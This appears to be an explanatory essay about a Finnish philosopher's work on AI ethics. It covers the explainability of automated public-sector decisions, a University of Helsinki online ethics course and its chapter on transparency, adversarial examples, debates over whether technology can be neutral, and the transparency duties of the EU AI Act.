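The expert group thought this misidentified the problem. Legal assessments often rest on probabilities too, such as how likely an offender is to reoffend. The group added that predictions from machine learning are often better than those from other methods, though it gave no evidence. It saw the central problem as opacity, or a lack of explainability. Nobody may know whether the facts behind a prediction are legally relevant, and the person affected can't tell which fact would have had to be different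 to change the decision.

This closely resembles the test that Rusanen had adapted from James Woodward in the thesis, by which a good explanation shows how things would have been if conditions had been different. Rusanen may have helped word the statement, but the whole group issued it, and the idea is common.

The group also warned that decisions based on fixed rules are more complicated than they look. Turning a legal norm into yes-or-no rules can introduce bias, and in practice a program may add up points instead. For example, an authority might grant support to anyone with at least 5 points, giving 3 for a low income, 3 for a disability and 2 for living alone, so that any two are enough. The authority would have set every rule in advance, as the Ministry of Justice wanted, but it would be hard to say which legal norm the total corresponds to.

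Another difficulty was that many systems only assist officials, for example by drafting a decision that an official completes. The group discussed a trial of one such system in child protection, in which several authorities flagged warning signs in their registers. When a child's score passed a threshold, the system sent an alert, and the authorities could then investigate whether the child needed protection. Formally, the system only assisted them, but the group asked whether its recommendation in effect became an administrative decision if officials opened an inquiry solely because of its summary. The group advised the Ministry of Justice to leave assistive systems out of the legislation for now, because regulating them would first require a closer study of the technology and how officials use it.

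## The Ethics of AI course and Rusanen's public positions

The University of Helsinki opened Ethics of AI on 27 November 2020, eleven weeks after Rusanen signed the expert group's statement. The idea dated from late winter 2019. In *Understanding the ethics of AI is a necessary civic skill*, the research centre FCAI's March 2022 version of the interview about student demand, Rusanen recalls that FCAI's Teemu Roos and Patrik Floréen suggested it. Roos and his collaborators had made Elements of AI, a free online introduction to AI, so the format already existed. Rusanen had taught online before and took the lead. Planning and building the course took almost a year.

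Rusanen was the course's lead instructor. Her co-developers were the computer scientist Jukka K. Nurminen and Santeri Räisänen, who later studied the history of AuroraAI. The University of Helsinki also credits Sasu Tarkoma, another computer scientist, and Saara Halmetoja, who drew the illustrations. The course pages don't show who wrote which part, so the claims on them are best attributed to the whole team.

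The Ministry of Finance and the cities of Helsinki, London and Amsterdam were partners and supplied real cases. In Helsinki's case, the city considers using residents' health data to find people at high risk of conditions such as heart disease and invite them for check-ups. This could improve their health and save money, but residents may never have expected the city to use their records this way. The ministry's case is about recommending public services by algorithm, which was also the idea behind AuroraAI.

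The home page of the University of Helsinki's *Ethics of AI* course lists seven chapters, covering an introduction, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), accountability, transparency, human rights, fairness and AI ethics in practice. The course is worth two credits and requires no programming. It has no videos, so it works on a phone with a slow connection. The Finnish and Swedish versions, which the university had promised for early 2021, were due to open that November.

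In 2021 the course had more than 2,000 active students, and more than 60,000 people browsed the material. FCAI doesn't report how many students finished, and newer figures don't seem to be public. Interest continued, at least among educators, since AI4Europe's catalogue entry *The principle of Transparency*, updated in May 2023, lists the course's fourth chapter as teaching material.

### The chapter on transparency

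*Transparency in AI*, the fourth chapter of the University of Helsinki's Ethics of AI course, begins with an invented facial recognition system called MYFACE. The system works well at an airport until it starts marking harmless people as dangerous, and several of them are arrested. The course team gives three reasons why someone should be able to explain the mistake. Authorities and companies have to justify decisions that affect people, who may want to appeal. People have a right to know how others track them and what others infer about them. And anyone who releases a technology has a duty, within reason, to find out what it might do.

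These reasons require different information. A traveller under arrest needs to know why the system picked them out, while the developers need to know how it behaves with everyone else. The team therefore treats transparency as an ideal that can help with ethical problems, not as an ethical value in itself. People who call for transparency often assume that it leads to accountability, as Aula and Erkkilä (2024) note in *AI and transparency*. But finding out why MYFACE failed wouldn't settle who should compensate the travellers.

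Transparency broadly means openness about an AI system and its use. Explainability, the demand for understandable reasons, is narrower. The University of Helsinki's *What is transparency?* notes that people sometimes use the two words as synonyms, and that "transparency" can mean a general ideal of openness, explanations that ordinary users can follow, or a property of the system.

Transparency, as a property of a system, means that people can understand how the whole system works (simulatability), what each part contributes (decomposability) and which rule it follows (algorithmic transparency). Anyone can understand the points formula for granting support, with its threshold of 5, in all three ways. A deep learning system is less transparent in all three. It calculates with a huge number of values adjusted during training, and a person could read every one without learning why the system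 classified a traveller as dangerous. The team calls many of the most efficient systems black boxes "almost by definition" and reports that researchers don't expect to make them fully transparent. The discussion has moved to how much transparency is enough.

Sandra Wachter and colleagues propose telling people the smallest change that would have given them the result they wanted. Suppose an authority refuses a benefit to someone who earns 1,300 euros a month because the limit is 1,200. The explanation would state the limit and add that the applicant would qualify by earning 100 euros less. One can work this out by trying different incomes, without opening the black box.

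The team objects that people also have a right to know when the system makes a mistake. For example, the system might have wrongly learned to count a certain postcode against applicants. Trying different postcodes would show that an applicant with another address would be accepted, but not how the address came to matter, which somebody has to know to repair the system. The team calls an investigation into how such a mistake arose an autopsy, citing a 2017 work by Rusanen and Petri Ylikoski, one of her thesis supervisors.

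Publishing the program code doesn't solve the problem either. The team shows a short program that draws 2,000 people at random from a register and labels them an experimental group. It seems to be the code that chose the participants in Finland's basic income trial. Rusanen and a ministry colleague, Juuso Ouli, explained in JulkICT's *Tekoälyn läpinäkyvyys ja julkinen hallinto* (2019) that a special law obliged Kela, the national social insurance institution, to publish that code before the trial began. Most people can't read such code, and even an expert can't check the draw without the register. But an expert can see from the code that everyone in the register had the same chance of being chosen, and can tell the rest of us, so publishing code may be a little more useful than the team allows.

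The remaining options are charts, interactive tools and explanations in words. How well they work depends on the audience, since people in different cultures read images differently and some people know far more about technology than others. The team suggests that teaching people how algorithms work may be the most efficient way to make the boxes "less black". That seems right for the benefit applicant, but such teaching wouldn't help the travellers at the airport if MYFACE's own developers didn't know why it failed.

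Openness also has risks. The University of Helsinki's *Transparency and the risks of openness* recommends balancing openness against security, but in very general terms and without an example of abuse. If a tax office published its exact rules for choosing whom to inspect, for instance, people could use them to avoid inspection.

### What Rusanen means by an explanation

In *Pikseleitä, kohinaa ja haurautta* ("Pixels, noise and brittleness"), an essay for the Finnish philosophy magazine *niin & näin*, Rusanen (2019) discusses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead a system. For instance, a program that recognises pandas will label them gibbons once somebody adds a little noise to the pictures. Rusanen argues that the program isn't malfunctioning, because its developers trained it to classify pictures as accurately as possible and it uses any statistical pattern that helps,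 including patterns people can't see. Keeping a model secret is only a partial defence, because noise that misleads five models will probably mislead a sixth.

In the essay's strict sense, a model is fully transparent if a person with the input and the model's parameters can work through the computation step by step and reach the same output. Interpretability is about describing what the system represents. Some researchers had suggested that people could fully interpret these programs only by seeing the way the programs do. Rusanen answers that scientists can study a cat's colour vision without having a cat's experiences, as long as they have a testable model of it, and that the same is true of machines.

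An explanation has to answer a "why" or "how" question, preferably one with a contrast, such as why the program chose "gibbon" rather than "panda". It must identify what the result depended on, so accurate prediction isn't enough. In an example Rusanen borrows from Carl Craver, hearing the American national anthem at a stadium lets us predict that a football game is about to start, but the anthem doesn't explain the game.

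Engineers look for such dependencies by changing an input or a neuron and watching what happens. Rusanen accepts that this can show how a network reaches its answer, but denies that it can show why the network is solving this problem rather than another. That also takes mathematics, much as Rusanen and Lappi had argued about minds. A mechanist could reply that the network solves this problem because its developers chose a goal and a set of pictures, which are ordinary causes. But those choices don't explain why a faint pattern should help separate pandas from gibbons, and that part of the explanation is probably mathematical.

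Rusanen also asked to whom a system should be transparent. In slides from November 2019, *Läpinäkyvyydestä* ("On transparency"), Rusanen (2019) uses the philosopher Paul Humphreys's distinction between systems that nobody could see into even in principle and systems that are opaque to a particular person. The second kind of opacity depends on the person's memory, attention, language, culture and training. A programmer may want tools for examining the network's inner workings, but these are of little use to the person affected by a decision or the official who has to defend it.

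The most detailed treatment of the right to an explanation is in *Tekoälyn eettiset ohjeistukset* ("Ethical guidelines for AI"), a set of unsigned slides from the Ministry of Finance (Valtiovarainministeriö, 2021). They are probably Rusanen's, because the ministry's minutes (Valtiovarainministeriö, 2021) show that Rusanen introduced the discussion of AI ethics at a working group on 4 May that year. The slides again use the example of a person whose benefit application a machine has refused, and raise the issue of which "why" question the right covers.

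A general description of the system doesn't justify this refusal. A better answer gives the facts and rules behind the decision and says what would have changed the result, so that the applicant can appeal. But this describes the circumstances of the decision, not the process that produced it, so a fault in the system could stay hidden. Finding the fault requires describing the mechanism, which is often impossible for deep networks. That leaves testing, which estimates how often the system goes wrong. The slides cite work showing that researchers often can't reproduce each other's machine-learning results.

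By this reasoning, an applicant could have a right to an explanation that nobody is able to give. This seems to imply that authorities shouldn't use such systems for these decisions, though the slides don't draw that conclusion. They also raise the question of whether outright bans, like purely technical solutions, are a "quick fix".

### Ethics at the design meeting

According to the same slides, there are more than 180 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, and the early ones are loose collections of norms that can conflict in practice. The course has chapters on four of the five principles that the slides list as most common: avoiding harm, responsibility, transparency and fairness. Rusanen's criticism is mostly about how organisations apply their guidelines. In the University of Helsinki's launch announcement of November 2020, Rusanen said that they often do so in a half-baked way, which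 can amount to ethics washing, or polishing a public image on false grounds. Rusanen added that the problems have deep roots in society and that individual algorithms can't solve them.

In April 2021, in FCAI's *What are the ethics of artificial intelligence?*, Rusanen said that developers should discuss ethics at every design meeting. They should ask whom the product affects, how to protect those people's rights and what might happen to them. A final sign-off by an ethics adviser isn't enough. Helsinki's health-risk case suggests why. The team can still decide to leave out psychiatric records at the first meeting, but by the last one the model may depend on them, and the adviser can do little except approve or reject the system. An independent check at the end is still useful, which Rusanen doesn't deny, because developers have an interest in finishing their product.

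Rusanen also accused many companies of hypocrisy for promoting moral regulation in the EU while selling products to China for mass surveillance. Rusanen said some Finnish companies would "do well to improve in this area" but didn't name any, which makes the charge hard to check.

In the March 2022 interview, Rusanen told FCAI that people should understand at least how algorithms are used, so that they can judge whether things are developing in a good or bad direction. This is a sensible minimum, because a person can decide whether a city should predict heart disease from health records without knowing how the model works, as long as they know the city is doing it. Helsinki keeps a public register of its AI systems so that people can find this out.

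### Can technology be neutral?

In the April 2021 interview, Rusanen said that a technology "can be neutral, good in one application and less good in another". Unlocking a phone with a thumbprint is handy, but fingerprint recognition may be unacceptable elsewhere. Counting visitors in a shopping centre with cameras may at some point become surveillance. According to Rusanen, ethical problems usually come from how a technology is applied and the social context of that use.

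The German philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff (2025), in *The Ethics of AI*, calls the idea of an ethically neutral concept of AI, or of technology in general, "an illusion". His best argument is that companies make AI systems by collecting what millions of people write and do online, mostly without asking or paying them. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the model behind ChatGPT in 2022, on about 500 billion words of text gathered this way. If Mühlhoff is right that this is exploitation, then even someone who uses a chatbot only to polish a job application relies on it, and choosing a better application of AI wouldn't remove the problem.

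Rusanen could answer that this is a fact about certain companies, since a developer could train a model on texts whose authors had consented. Mühlhoff would say that today's AI owes its success to data taken without consent. They would partly be talking about different things, because a technique may be neutral even if every important product made with it is not.

Another Finnish philosopher, Pii Telakivi, finds values in what a device does for its user. In *Älysormusten ja -kellojen takana on uusliberalistinen ideologia, sanoo tekoälyfilosofi*, published in the magazine *Suomen Kuvalehti*, Rossi (2026) reports Telakivi's view that a neoliberal ideology lies behind smart rings and watches. Telakivi says constant attention to one's own body can keep a person from seeing wider social structures. For example, a ring that reports poor sleep every morning may lead a nurse to buy a better pillow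 instead of questioning the night shifts, even when the ring is used exactly as its makers intended. Context still matters, though, because a trade union could collect the same measurements from a thousand nurses and use them to argue against the shifts.

Rusanen's own position soon became more political. In September 2021 Gaudeamus published *Älykäs huominen* ("Intelligent tomorrow"), a short book by Myllymäki, Rusanen and colleagues (2021) with Rusanen's chapter "Algoritmien aakkoset" ("The ABC of algorithms"). The University of Helsinki's *Massive open online course Ethics of AI translated in Finnish and Swedish* includes a passage from the book in which Rusanen writes that AI ethics has become a question of "politics, money and power", and that the more these shape the aims of AI development, the more we need to discuss those aims.

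This partly answers the critics. Rusanen now looks for power in the goals of development, which people set before anyone uses the product. But the passage is still compatible with the view that powerful people build neutral tools for their own ends. Rusanen went further in the April interview, saying that politicians and developers have to consider which "default citizen" they organise AI-based public services around. If they have in mind someone with a steady job and a smartphone, the service will suit other people badly, however fair the officials who run it. The choice of default citizen therefore builds a value into the system itself, which is a good reason to discuss ethics at design meetings. So the claim about neutrality is best read as applying to general techniques, such as fingerprint matching, and not to finished systems.

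### EU rules and chatbots

In April 2021 Rusanen expected the forthcoming draft EU rules on AI to emphasise human rights, forbid some things and identify applications with a high risk of abuse, possibly including facial recognition. The resulting law, the AI Act, entered into force in August 2024, according to Tulonen's (2025) law thesis *EU:n tekoälyasetuksen merkitys yhdenvertaisuuden toteutumiselle*. The transparency duties in its Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. They can cover organisations of any size, depending on how they use AI, according to Koivukangas (2026) in *Katso Jonna Muurisen vinkit*. Article 50 mainly requires disclosure, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. This is transparency in the broad sense, but it doesn't include explaining to benefit applicants why they were refused.

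Rusanen's one known statement on generative AI comes from a university panel held after ChatGPT's release, probably in 2023. According to the University of Helsinki's *ChatGPT and the University panel at the Datafication Research Festival*, Rusanen wanted people to stop talking about the intelligence or consciousness of such systems, and joined a discussion of how well users can spot bias in them. Dropping "consciousness" is easy to reconcile with Rusanen's earlier work, but dropping "intelligence" is harder because the 2018 article with Lappi and Pekkanen defined intelligent behaviour as flexible, purposeful action in a changing environment. By that definition, whether chatbots are intelligent depends on what they can do, and the answer may have changed since the panel. Rusanen doesn't appear to have commented in the Finnish media on superintelligence or the risk of human extinction.
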